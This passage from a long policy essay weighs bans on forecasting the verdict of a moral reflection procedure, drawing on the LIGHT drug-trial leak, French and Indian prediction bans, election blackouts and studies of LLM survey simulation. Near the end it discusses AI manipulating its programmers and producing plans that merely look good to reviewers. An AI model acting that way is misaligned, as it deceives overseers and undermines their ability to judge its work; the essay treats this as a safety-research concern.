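After the first analysis, the Contrave group had 84 further events and the placebo group had 65. Nissen said that nobody could tell whether the early result had been luck or the drug did harm over time. If Contrave made no difference, a gap at least as large as 59 to 35, in either direction, would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But people are more likely to hear about a lucky interim result, because a company has more reason to publicise it. Nissen complained that Orexigen had been willing to release the favourable early data but not the later results. A bloc with access to several forecasts would have the same reason to leak only the one that suited it.

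BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reports that the shares fell 14 percent when the later results came out. An investor sued, alleging that the company had misled shareholders about the trial, and FindLaw's *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics, Inc* (2018) records that an appeals court revived part of the case. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency finished a review of the drug, called *Mysimba* in Europe, and found that its safety for the heart beyond a year of use was still uncertain. Results from a new trial are expected in 2028, thirteen years after LIGHT ended.

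The leak was not the only problem. After a year, about 63 percent of the patients on Contrave and 74 percent of those on placebo had stopped taking their tablets, so even completing the trial might have left doubts. But the completed trial would have recorded 378 events instead of 243, and the FDA might have accepted its results if Orexigen had kept the early ones secret.

LIGHT suggests that a ban on forecasts may need to last even after the choosers have committed to a procedure. LIGHT's sponsor and doctors had already agreed on one, but an early result ruined it because people could act on that result before the trial ended. If delegates to an assembly read in the second week that they would probably reach a secular verdict, some might stop arguing and others might refuse to listen. A ban on forecasting any procedure that living people carry out would have to last until the verdict. CEV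 would be less vulnerable, since nobody has to keep debating once the AI has the information it needs.

A less informative message might have saved the trial. Pink Sheet's *CV Trial Interim Data Disclosures Need FDA Guidance, Stakeholders Say* reports a proposal that monitoring committees tell the sponsor or the FDA only that they have ruled out a given level of risk. In LIGHT, that message would have implied only that the measured hazard ratio was no higher than about 1.31. Contrave could still have been good for the heart or somewhat bad for it, so Orexigen would have had no striking result to put in a patent. The one-bit screen relies on the same idea, that a reviewer can rule out a disaster without revealing which side is ahead.

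Secrecy is harder to maintain when somebody has a legitimate use for an early result. In *Data Monitoring Committees*, Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018) include trials whose interim data could support a drug's approval among the difficult cases. Thomas Fleming had chaired the monitoring committee for the LIGHT study. The FDA, however, has a strong threat against sponsors who break the rules. AJMC's *Results and lessons from the abandoned LIGHT study* quotes a warning by Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty that after repeated breaches the agency may have to demand full safety studies before approving any drug. Drug companies would then wait years longer to sell their products. The people choosing a reflection procedure would have no comparable authority above them unless they created one.

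### Which kind of information hazard

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways true information can do harm. LIGHT's early results fit what he calls a biasing hazard, since they could push doctors and patients further from the truth. A public forecast of a moral verdict is closer to an unveiling hazard, the harm done by lifting a shared veil of ignorance that some markets and policies need in order to work. A forecast could also create a commitment hazard, because a bloc that knows it will lose cannot convincingly promise to accept the result. If only one bloc had the forecast, that would create an information asymmetry hazard, and the others might refuse any procedure it proposed because they suspected it knew something they didn't.

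How long information must stay secret depends on which kind of hazard it is. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, dangerous for as long as somebody could build the virus from it. An unveiling hazard mostly ends once people have made their bargain and can no longer withdraw. But a forecast is harder to contain in one respect. A government can show a virus's sequence to trustworthy scientists, whereas a forecast could do harm even if the people choosing a procedure were honest, because they would then know which one to prefer.

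### Cryptographic weaknesses found twice

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

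If Anthropic alone had found the weaknesses and kept quiet, its silence would not have stopped OpenAI from finding them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so anyone with a capable enough model can look for them. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The same would be true of a moral forecast based on public information about people's values, so a laboratory that refused to make one could protect the choosers only until another laboratory tried.

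The delay may still be worthwhile, because the old weaknesses will matter much less once banks and governments have changed their cryptography. In July, Anthropic had published other attacks its model helped to find, but keeping those secret would have gained little. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. It notes that neither affected any system in use.

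Admitting that a secret exists also has drawbacks. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of conflicting warnings about encryption that rattled markets. People who learned that a sealed forecast existed might try to guess what it contained, and a bloc that already expected to lose might assume the worst. Cryptographers can test whether an attack on encryption works, but nobody can check a forecast of a long reflection until the reflection is over.

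### What makes ignorance last

Chosen ignorance has lasted best where few people could reveal the answer and the others trusted them. Only two people knew the true rate of the Muon g-2 clock. The RECOVERY board could withhold results from a regulator because the regulator accepted that an independent board should hold them. By contrast, more than 100 people knew the LIGHT trial's results, and some of them worked for a company that could profit from releasing them.

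A known end date also makes secrecy easier to bear. Physicists can wait months for a number if they know they will see it once they finish the analysis. People choosing a reflection procedure might negotiate for years without a deadline, and somebody would get another chance to look each month. They could set a date by which they had to sign or let the ban lapse, but a bloc that wanted the forecast could then stall until that date.

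Chosen ignorance also requires that people want not to know, or at least expect that knowing will harm them. Not wanting to know is enough to keep someone from reading their Stasi file, and the threat of a second trial may be enough to keep a drug company from looking. A bloc that is sure a forecast would vindicate it has neither reason to avoid one. It may see the ban as the only thing keeping everyone else from recognizing that it is right.

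## Laws that have forbidden predictions

Keeping a forecast from people who want to see it would probably require a law, and few such laws exist. France forbids people to predict how individual judges will behave, India forbids doctors to tell parents the sex of a foetus, and several countries restrict early election results and exit polls. Some of these laws cover facts rather than forecasts, but all are meant to stop people from acting on an answer they could get early.

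### Predicting French judges

In 2016 France decided to put nearly all its court decisions online for free, eventually about two million a year. Many judges feared that companies would use the decisions to profile them. When parliament debated a justice reform in 2018 and 2019, the Senate wanted to prevent readers from identifying judges, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union. The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, kept the names and banned certain uses of them instead.

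Article 33 of the reform forbids reusing the identities of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). A company may still use the facts of a case to estimate how a court will decide it, provided it does not use the judge's identity.

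On 21 March 2019, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban in Article 33. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and help people choose a court for its likely verdict, a practice known as forum shopping, and it found no breach of the right to a fair trial. People could use forecasts to choose a reflection procedure in the same way, so Article 33 is the closest existing law to a ban on forecasting moral verdicts.

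The judges' union argues that profiles mislead people as well as pressuring judges. A presiding judge may look lenient because of decisions made by a panel whose other members change at almost every hearing. Small samples also mislead. If a judge has granted 25 of 50 similar requests, the margin of error on that rate is about 14 percentage points, so many apparent differences between judges would be due to chance.

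In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a developer of SupraLegem, a French site that analysed court decisions, writes under the name pommedeterresautee that judges' names did not improve the site's model but did make misuse easier. This suggests that the ban on analysing judges by name takes little away from ordinary legal research. But if names never improved a prediction, nobody could gain much by shopping for a judge, so defenders of the ban have to assume that names are informative for some purposes.

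Critics reply that the public should be able to see how judges use their power. Several lawyers' unions and a smaller judges' union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, want published decisions to keep judges' names. The association of lawyers who appear before France's highest courts adds that litigants may need to know a judge's record to challenge that judge for bias. In the United States, companies openly sell profiles of judges, and no law restricts them. American courts still function, but this doesn't show that profiling is harmless, because lawyers may be exploiting it in ways that are hard to measure.

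The ministry's working group heard of no prosecutions under Article 33 in the six years after it passed. Legal publishers and technology companies had avoided profiling, so the threat of punishment seems to have deterred established businesses with offices in France. Other people still profiled judges in private, sometimes starting with a simple web search, and foreign operators were largely beyond the reach of French law. The group took the absence of prosecutions as a sign that the ban was ineffective. It could equally mean that companies obeyed, but it does show that prosecutors were not catching those who broke the ban.

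The working group therefore proposed removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from the public database. Under the proposal, businesses and researchers who needed fuller versions could get them by signing an agreement that limited their use. Article 10 of a 2026 criminal justice bill took up part of this idea. It would have hidden names in the database and in copies of decisions given to outsiders, although the Senate exempted lawyers, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale.

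In June 2026, deputies in the lower house voted to delete Article 10. One of them, Houlié (2026), argued in *Amendement N° 6* that hiding the names would make decisions harder to understand and might let private companies capture data that belonged to everyone. In *Amendement N° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) also defended public access to decisions.

French officials had concluded that the way to stop a prediction was to withhold the data behind it. That would be very difficult for a moral forecast, because a court can delete a judge's name, but people reveal their values in surveys, sermons, votes and what they post online. A government could perhaps hide the names of an assembly's delegates until they met. That would prevent forecasts about particular delegates, but a forecaster who knew how delegates would be selected could still predict what a typical assembly would conclude.

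### The sex of a foetus in India

Ultrasound spread through India in the 1980s and 1990s, and many families who wanted sons used it to decide whether to abort a pregnancy. Parliament responded in 1994 with what is now the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act. The Act, in force since 1996, forbids anyone to use a prenatal test to determine the sex of a fetus, and forbids those who carry out permitted tests to reveal the sex "by words, signs or in any other manner". A doctor who breaks the law faces up to three years in prison for a first offence and five for a later one, and can lose their medical licence.

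The Act still allows tests for disease, so a doctor doing a routine scan may see the sex of the foetus but must not disclose it. India has tried something like the one-bit screen on a national scale. The screen is weak because whoever does the scan can sell the rest of what it shows. A doctor can convey the sex with a nod, and parents who paid to learn it are unlikely to complain. A safety reviewer with access to a moral forecast could signal which side it favoured just as easily.

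Officials usually can't observe a doctor revealing a fetus's sex, so they regulate the clinics, the machines and the paperwork. Clinics must register and fill in Form F for each scan of a pregnant woman. Supreme Court Observer's *Deficiencies under PCPNDT Act, 1994* (2026) reports that in June 2026 India's Supreme Court held that blanks in the form are not trivial clerical errors and count as breaches of the ban on revealing or determining sex unless the contrary is proved. This makes enforcement easier, but it can put a doctor who merely forgot to complete a form in the same position as one who took money to reveal a fetus's sex.

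Enforcement began slowly. In February 2005 India had 25,770 registered clinics and other units, but authorities had seized or sealed only 33 ultrasound machines, according to the Parliament of India. By March 2023 they had seized or sealed 3,521, Business Standard reports. Courts have since limited officials' powers. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Dismissed Appeal To Maintain Seal On Sonography Machine* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let officials keep a machine sealed indefinitely just because proceedings were pending.

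Authorities had brought 4,641 cases by March 2020, according to figures given to India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2020). Two-thirds were still pending. Courts had convicted in 607 cases, about 40 percent of those they had finished, and 142 doctors had temporarily lost their licences. ThePrint reports that total convictions rose from 271 in 2015 to 713 in 2023, an increase of about 55 a year.

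A rough calculation shows how small that is. Without sex selection, about 950 girls are born for every 1,000 boys, but in India the figure was 907 in 2018–20. With around 12.5 million boys born there each year, roughly half a million girls are missing annually, or nearly 10,000 for each conviction. Some of those girls were born but never registered, and one convicted doctor may have scanned thousands of women, but a doctor who broke the law still ran little risk of conviction.

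Cheaper technology has made the Act harder to enforce. A portable ultrasound machine fits in a car, so a doctor can scan women in a private house and leave before inspectors arrive. A laboratory can also look for male DNA in the mother's blood within the first two or three months of pregnancy, and the sample can be sent abroad. Seizing ultrasound machines does not stop these tests, and it is hard to tell from official statistics how many parents use them. India has also tried to make sex determination services harder to find. In 2016 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo told the Supreme Court that they would block advertisements for them, but families can still ask neighbours where to go.

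India's Sample Registration System, a large official survey, recorded 883 girls born per 1,000 boys in 2001–03, 909 in 2011–13, 896 in 2015–17, 907 in 2018–20 and 917 in 2021–23. Press Information Bureau's *National-Level Sensitization Meeting Convened by Ministry of Health and Family Welfare* (2025) reports that the health ministry credits stronger enforcement for the recent improvement. According to Medical Dialogues, the Supreme Court also noted an improvement in its 2026 ruling and cited a survey that found 1,020 females per 1,000 males. But that survey counted people of all ages, and women tend to live longer, so it is weak evidence about the sex ratio at birth.

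The timing gives the ministry's explanation some support, since convictions and the ratio rose together after 2015. But the government also began a national campaign that year to encourage families to value daughters, and more women were getting an education. Smaller families may have lowered the ratio, because parents who plan only two children have fewer chances of a son. A low ratio doesn't prove that the Act failed, because ultrasound became far more common after 1996 and the ratio might have fallen further without a ban.

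A ban on a prediction is much easier to maintain, and much less necessary, once few people want to act on what they would learn. South Korea banned doctors from revealing a foetus's sex in 1987, but the shortage of girls still worsened for several years. By the late 2000s the sex ratio was normal again, largely because fewer parents insisted on a son. In 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban, partly because the preference for sons had declined.

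### Election results and exit polls

Because of Canada's time zones, officials in the east start counting votes while people in the west are still voting. From 1938 Canadian law restricted early reports of the results. A later version of the law, section 329 of the Canada Elections Act, forbade anyone to transmit the result from one electoral district to the public in another before all the polling stations there had closed. The maximum fine was $25,000, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation.

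In Canada's federal election of November 2000, Paul Bryan of British Columbia posted results from 32 districts in Atlantic Canada on a website while polling stations in the west were still open. He had announced his plan beforehand, and an official had warned him that it was illegal. A court fined him $1,000. He argued that the ban violated his freedom of expression, and the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada.

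In *R. v. Bryan* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by five votes to four, a ban on publishing election results in districts where polls were still open. The majority agreed that the ban limited free expression but thought the limit was justified. The ban's main purpose was "informational equality", so that western voters would not have information that eastern voters had lacked when they voted. The majority gave weight to a 2005 poll in which 70 percent of Canadians considered this equality important. It also pointed out that the ban only delayed the news by two or three hours.

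The four dissenting judges thought the government had not proved any harm. An expert had testified that early results affect turnout only if people know, or can work out, who will win. Bryan had published results from 32 of 301 districts, too few to show who would govern. Canada had also staggered its voting hours so that most of the country finished voting at about the same time. The dissenters also said that communications technology had made the ban obsolete.

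Morris Fish, one of the majority judges, admitted that technology had made the ban less effective but thought it still helped by stopping the news from spreading widely. The 2005 poll came with a sceptical comment from the journalism professor Chris Waddell, quoted in TheCourt.ca's *R v Bryan*. He noted that people could email and text many others at once, and called the blackout "more a fiction" for anyone determined to follow the count.

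Social media soon made the ban even harder to enforce, because ordinary voters in Halifax could share results with strangers in Vancouver. Parliament repealed section 329 in 2014, seven years after the court had upheld it, so the ban did not apply to the 2015 election. Canada still has a narrower rule against publishing new opinion polls on election day while local polling stations are open.

France still forbids publishing early results or new polls until the last polling stations on the mainland close at 8 pm. The fine for publishing a poll can reach €75,000. Many polling stations close earlier, and pollsters use counts from a sample of them to estimate the national result. Belgian and Swiss news sites, which French law does not bind, have published such estimates before 8 pm. During the 2012 presidential election, French Twitter users passed the figures on in code, with Dutch cheese standing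 for François Hollande. They used the hashtag #RadioLondres, named after the BBC's wartime broadcasts to occupied France.

The French government could not stop Belgian newspapers from publishing, but it could shorten the time in which a leak mattered. In 2016 France moved the normal closing time for presidential elections from 6 pm to 7 pm and kept the 8 pm limit for large cities. This gave pollsters about an hour, instead of two, to count ballots before the announcement. Canada's staggered hours worked similarly. People choosing a reflection procedure could likewise agree on everything else first, so that they needed to stay ignorant only during a short final vote.

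### How the three compare with a moral forecast

| What the law restricts | Cost of an answer | Who can get it | Visibility of its use | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about French judges | Low, since the decisions are free online | Anyone who can analyse the decisions | Low, unless someone publishes or sells the profile | Permanent |
| The sex of a foetus in India | The price of a scan or blood test | Clinics, laboratories and owners of portable machines | Hidden within a family, but visible in national birth statistics | Permanent, though each pregnancy lasts months |
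| Early election results | Almost nothing once officials start counting | Anyone who hears the count or sees a leaked estimate | High if published, low if a voter uses it privately | Hours |
| Forecasts of moral verdicts | Perhaps high at first, then falling | Perhaps a few laboratories at first, then many users | Low, because a bloc can give other reasons for its choice | Possibly years |

A ban on moral forecasts would share the weaknesses of all three laws. Users could hide what they had done, as people who profile French judges do, and the ban might have to last far longer than an election night. It would be most likely to work early on, if only a few companies could make a credible forecast. French legal publishers stopped profiling judges without any prosecutions, and large AI companies might be just as careful. Someone could still post an anonymous forecast online, but the choosers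 would have less reason to believe it than one from a well-known laboratory.

A ban that only partly works is much less useful for moral forecasts than for elections. A blackout that keeps early results from 95 percent of western voters has largely succeeded, because the other 5 percent can seldom change the outcome. But suppose 20 delegations are choosing a reflection procedure, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of obtaining a forecast despite the ban. The probability that none of them obtains one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one delegation will know the likely verdict. If that delegation expects to lose, it alone may be able to wreck the agreement.

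India can also measure how badly its ban is working, because millions of hidden decisions add up to a shortage of girls. The choosers would make one decision and might never repeat it. If a bloc rejected a procedure, nobody could tell from that refusal alone whether the bloc had seen a forecast.

These laws differ from a ban on moral forecasts in whom they protect. The French ban protects judges from pressure, and the Indian ban protects girls from their parents' preference for sons. Both can be justified even if the litigants and parents are no better off for not knowing, whereas a ban on moral forecasts would have to benefit the people it kept ignorant. Some of those people would disagree that it did.

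Canada's ban comes closer, since it was meant to benefit voters. But the court was concerned that some voters knew more than others, and that unfairness would have disappeared if everyone could have seen the same results before voting. Giving every bloc the same forecast would also remove the unfairness, but the losing blocs would then learn that they were about to lose.

Courts and elections can also function despite predictions because people cannot easily opt out of them. A French defendant who learns that a judge is severe still has to appear in court, and a Canadian who learns that their party has lost still has to live under the new government. People choosing a reflection procedure can refuse to take part. A forecast is therefore more dangerous to their agreement than to a trial or an election, but a ban is also harder to justify, because a bloc that declines to sign after reading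 a forecast may only be protecting itself from a bad bargain. Indian law, by contrast, sets out to prevent a wrong, the abortion of foetuses because they are female.

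## Enforcing a ban when anyone can run a forecast

Cheap scans and blood tests weakened India's ban on sex determination years after Parliament passed it. A ban on moral forecasts would have this problem from the start, because anyone with an account at an AI company can already have a language model imitate survey respondents or simulate a debate. These simulations are often wrong, but a wrong forecast can still break up an agreement if the disappointed side believes it.

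### Predicting survey answers

Much of the current work builds on two projects from 2024. In one, a team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model imitate them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the imitations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The other project, *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024), drew on nine centuries of text and 18 language models of past periods, and gave AI systems the task of anticipating moral progress.

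Peng and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which they gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting "digital twin" with the real person on new questions, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, so the twins poorly predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

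Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested newer systems on a workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Fourteen of the systems were "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. All fourteen predicted individuals' answers worse than a simple table of how often other respondents had chosen each answer. This was partly because the models had only eleven facts about each person, such as age and education. With the same facts, even a regression fitted to real respondents improved on the table by just 1 percent. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that language models do not always beat a program that only measures how similar two questions are in meaning.

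A bloc that wants to know a procedure's verdict cares more about groups than individuals, and groups may be easier to predict. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave models the most common answers of demographic groups in China and the United States to a survey from 2011 and 2012, along with later news events, and tested how well they predicted the same groups' answers about six years later. The best models scored about 80 percent, with partial credit for near misses. But the paper did not compare this score with the simplest rule, that each group will repeat its last answer. The later answers also date from 2017 and 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

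Progress on predicting individuals over time looks slow. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had models predict how members of a long-running American study would answer in 2019, given their earlier answers. The best model was right 65 percent of the time. They estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much training compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent. They tested fairly small models without the later training that teaches reasoning, so current systems may do better.

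### Predicting changes of mind

A reflection procedure is supposed to change people's minds, and models have predicted such changes badly. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 simulated panel members from real survey records and had them debate in groups of six, repeating the exercise with six language models. Among real panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after the presentations and reading, and 59.2 percent at the end. Support in the simulated panels started between 29 and 89 percent, depending on the model, and all six panels ended with a majority for stopping construction. A forecast that the real panel's support would stay the same would have been within three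 points of the final result.

A forecast built from the simulated debates would leave out much of the persuasion that an assembly exists to allow. The debates look convincing because the agents answer one another's arguments and many change sides. But in a related experiment on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing what the others had written, and with five of the six models, the groups still ended up in nearly the same place on average.

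*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compares AI simulations with a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. The voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale afterwards. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulated the same voters, their hostility rose by 0.50 points. In simulations by models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, it fell by five to seven times as much as in real life, and with a DeepSeek model it barely changed. The comparison is a little unfair, since the real voters talked to one another and the simulated ones only read the briefings. Newer models may do better, although Jang and colleagues used several current ones.

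Such disagreements between models could help or hinder negotiations. If two blocs consulted different models and each received a forecast that procedure P would vindicate its own views, both might sign, like Bostrom's Taliban member and Humanist. If the forecasts instead led bloc A to prefer P and bloc B to prefer Q, the blocs would deadlock over forecasts that might both be worthless.

### AI against expert forecasters

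The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on ordinary questions about future events. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

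A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this objection by comparing current forecasters with current bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points.

Forecasting a moral verdict is harder because the question is conditional on the choosers adopting a particular procedure. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts expect gradual improvement. The institute is measuring this ability with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. They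 cannot rerun a society's long reflection in the same way.

AI would also keep changing during a reflection that lasted years, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast it changes. According to Alexander, forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

None of these studies measures how well AI can forecast the result of years of reflection. No one knows the true verdict, so a forecast can't be scored. Evidence from short deliberations suggests that current simulations would be unreliable, but people may trust them anyway. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a start-up based on Park's work, has raised $100 million. They also found that experts mostly failed to predict how digital twins would behave, so a bloc might have trouble judging how reliable a forecast was.

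### The price of 10,000 deliberations

Suppose a forecaster copies the design that Jang and colleagues used, in which six agents each speak once in each of three rounds, and adds a final vote. Assume that each speech takes 250 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Assume also that the instructions, the agent's profile and a briefing take 1,000 tokens. Before speaking, an agent reads those 1,000 tokens and every earlier speech. Over 18 speeches, the agents read

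*18 × 1,000 + 250 × (0 + 1 + … + 17) = 56,250 tokens*.

For the vote, each of the six reads the whole debate, which adds

*6 × (1,000 + 18 × 250) = 33,000 tokens*.

The speeches in each deliberation come to 4,500 tokens, and the votes add almost nothing to that. For 10,000 deliberations, the model therefore reads about 893 million tokens and writes 45 million. The table uses the prices that OpenAI listed in autumn 2026.

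| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of 10,000 deliberations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $112 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $11,175 |

OpenAI also sells a slower service that halves the price of Astra. The cost of a debate rises faster than its length because each agent rereads everything. With ten times as many speeches, the cheapest model would cost about $4,700.

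Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80 percent in July, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The same 10,000 deliberations would have cost about $1,160 before the cut and about $230 after it.

With 10,000 runs, the margin of error on the share that reach a particular verdict is at most one percentage point. This margin is misleading because it covers only random variation between runs. In the tests on Korean policy questions, the models' simulated opinions differed from real ones by an average of 23 to 31 points, and more runs would not reduce that error.

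### Rules for companies that host models

Forecasts are easiest to stop when people run them on an AI company's computers. The company receives every request, so it can train the model to decline prohibited ones, add a separate filter, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Large companies would probably comply, as French legal publishers did with the ban on profiling judges.

A ban would be hard to enforce because a moral forecast looks a lot like market research. A request for a model to answer as a 50-year-old Catholic nurse reads the same whether the customer is testing a slogan or simulating an assembly, and the company may not see what the customer does with the answers. Suppose that one request in 100,000 belongs to a forbidden forecast, and that a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest. The filter would block about 100 innocent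 requests for each forbidden one.

A company could do better by looking at whole accounts, since a forecaster would send many similar requests. But pollsters and social scientists do this too, so the company would have to ask large customers what they were working on and decide whether to believe them. It would also have a commercial reason not to ask too many questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found decision models from eleven providers on a single online marketplace, and had fourteen of the models answer a 68-question survey for 100 simulated people for a total of $1.27. If one provider turned a customer away, the customer could try many others unless the ban covered them all.

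Open-weight models are a bigger problem. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and no company sees the requests. Using a private copy would sacrifice little accuracy, at least in forecasting survey answers. Pi and colleagues trained an open model with nine billion parameters that scored 80 percent on American groups, while the best hosted model they tried scored 78 percent. A government could forbid the release of future models, but it could not recall existing copies.

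Open models also make anonymous forecasts more believable. If the author names an open model and publishes the code, anyone can rerun the forecast and get roughly the same result. A matching result would prove only that the author had not made the numbers up, but people in a tense negotiation could easily mistake it for proof that the forecast was accurate.

### Rules on computing power

Governments can detect the training of a large model much more easily than its use. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that consume a great deal of electricity. The European Union's AI Act takes advantage of this by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

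Running a model takes roughly two calculations per parameter for each token. With an open model of 14 billion parameters, the 10,000 deliberations priced above would need about

*2 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹*

calculations, around one 400,000th of the European threshold. A single chip that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about 18 hours. No inspector could find that by looking for unusual electricity bills.

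Limits on training would not keep the ability out of new models either. Ziems and colleagues found that models became steadily better at predicting survey answers and behaviour as training runs grew from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ calculations. The largest of those runs was 100,000 times smaller than the threshold. Yi 1.5 34B, the model that did best on their American study, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter for each token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

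Rules on computing power would be more useful if accurate forecasts needed enormous simulations. Suppose 500 simulated delegates each think for ten years, at ten tokens a second for eight hours a day. Together they produce about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, one such simulation takes about 10²³ calculations, and a hundred of them take 10²⁵. Only someone with a large data centre could do that quickly, so inspectors could focus on those centres.

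Regulators would still have to find out what a data centre's chips were calculating, and one that served millions of ordinary customers could run forecasts alongside its other work. A short simulated debate might also predict a long one fairly well. Meteorologists forecast rain without tracking every molecule of air, and nobody yet knows how much detail a moral forecast would need.

### AI that does not model people

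If rules on using models are hard to enforce, developers could instead try to build AI that can't forecast human judgement. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an idea of Yudkowsky's along these lines. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. A behaviorist genie would never model a mind in more detail than an approved set of simple models allowed, but it might still be excellent at engineering.

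Yudkowsky wanted this for several reasons, none of which concerned forecasting moral verdicts. An AI with no detailed understanding of its programmers would have a harder time manipulating them. It would also be less likely to commit what he calls mindcrime, which includes simulating a person in such detail that the simulation is conscious and can suffer. The second reason also applies to moral forecasts. If a faithful forecast required simulating thousands of delegates arguing for a century, the forecaster might create thousands of conscious beings and then delete them.

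Arbital outlines two ways to build a behaviorist genie, an AI restricted to approved models of minds. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. It needs a reliable way to tell when it is modelling a human, even indirectly through something humans have partly affected, such as prices, traffic or farmland. In the second, people build an AI from algorithms they understand, give it little ability to model humans and stop it from improving itself. They might have to approve each new subject before the AI could study it, which would be exhausting if it requested one every second.

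A commenter on the entry doubts that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also argues that an AI that becomes dangerous only when it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault that will cause trouble anyway.

A behaviorist genie might still be able to make moral forecasts, because the simple models it was allowed to use could be accurate enough. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that captures how often people give each answer and which answers tend to go together. It does not represent anyone's thoughts. The copula scored 0.824 on an overall measure of how closely simulated answers resembled real ones, and the best language model scored 0.813. An AI limited to statistics of this kind could still estimate what opinions an assembly would start with, and perhaps how it would vote.

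In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), the AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued more generally that safety researchers should pay more attention to advanced AI that works without modelling humans. One reason they gave is that an AI that has learned what people approve of may produce plans that merely look good to them, which makes their approval weaker evidence that a plan is sound. A safety reviewer who relied on an AI's preview of a moral verdict would face the same problem, because an AI that can predict the verdict may also be able to predict which description of it the reviewer would accept. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that an AI might pick up a model of humans anyway, from data that people had produced or selected.

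### Leaving human judgement out of the training data

Developers can keep a model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it before training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons in "Deep Ignorance" (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models performed much worse on questions about the subject and as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text added little of the missing knowledge. However, the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

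Human judgement is much harder to filter out of training data than a technical subject like virology, where papers use specialised terms that a filter can detect. People reveal how they judge one another in novels, court rulings, restaurant reviews and arguments about football, and removing all of those would leave very little text.

In experiments by Ziems and colleagues, the smaller models learned to predict survey answers from general web pages, without special training. Among the larger models, skill at simulating Canadians correlated most closely with scores on common-sense tests, and less closely with programming ability. Developers who managed to filter out the skill would therefore probably remove much of the model's common sense too.

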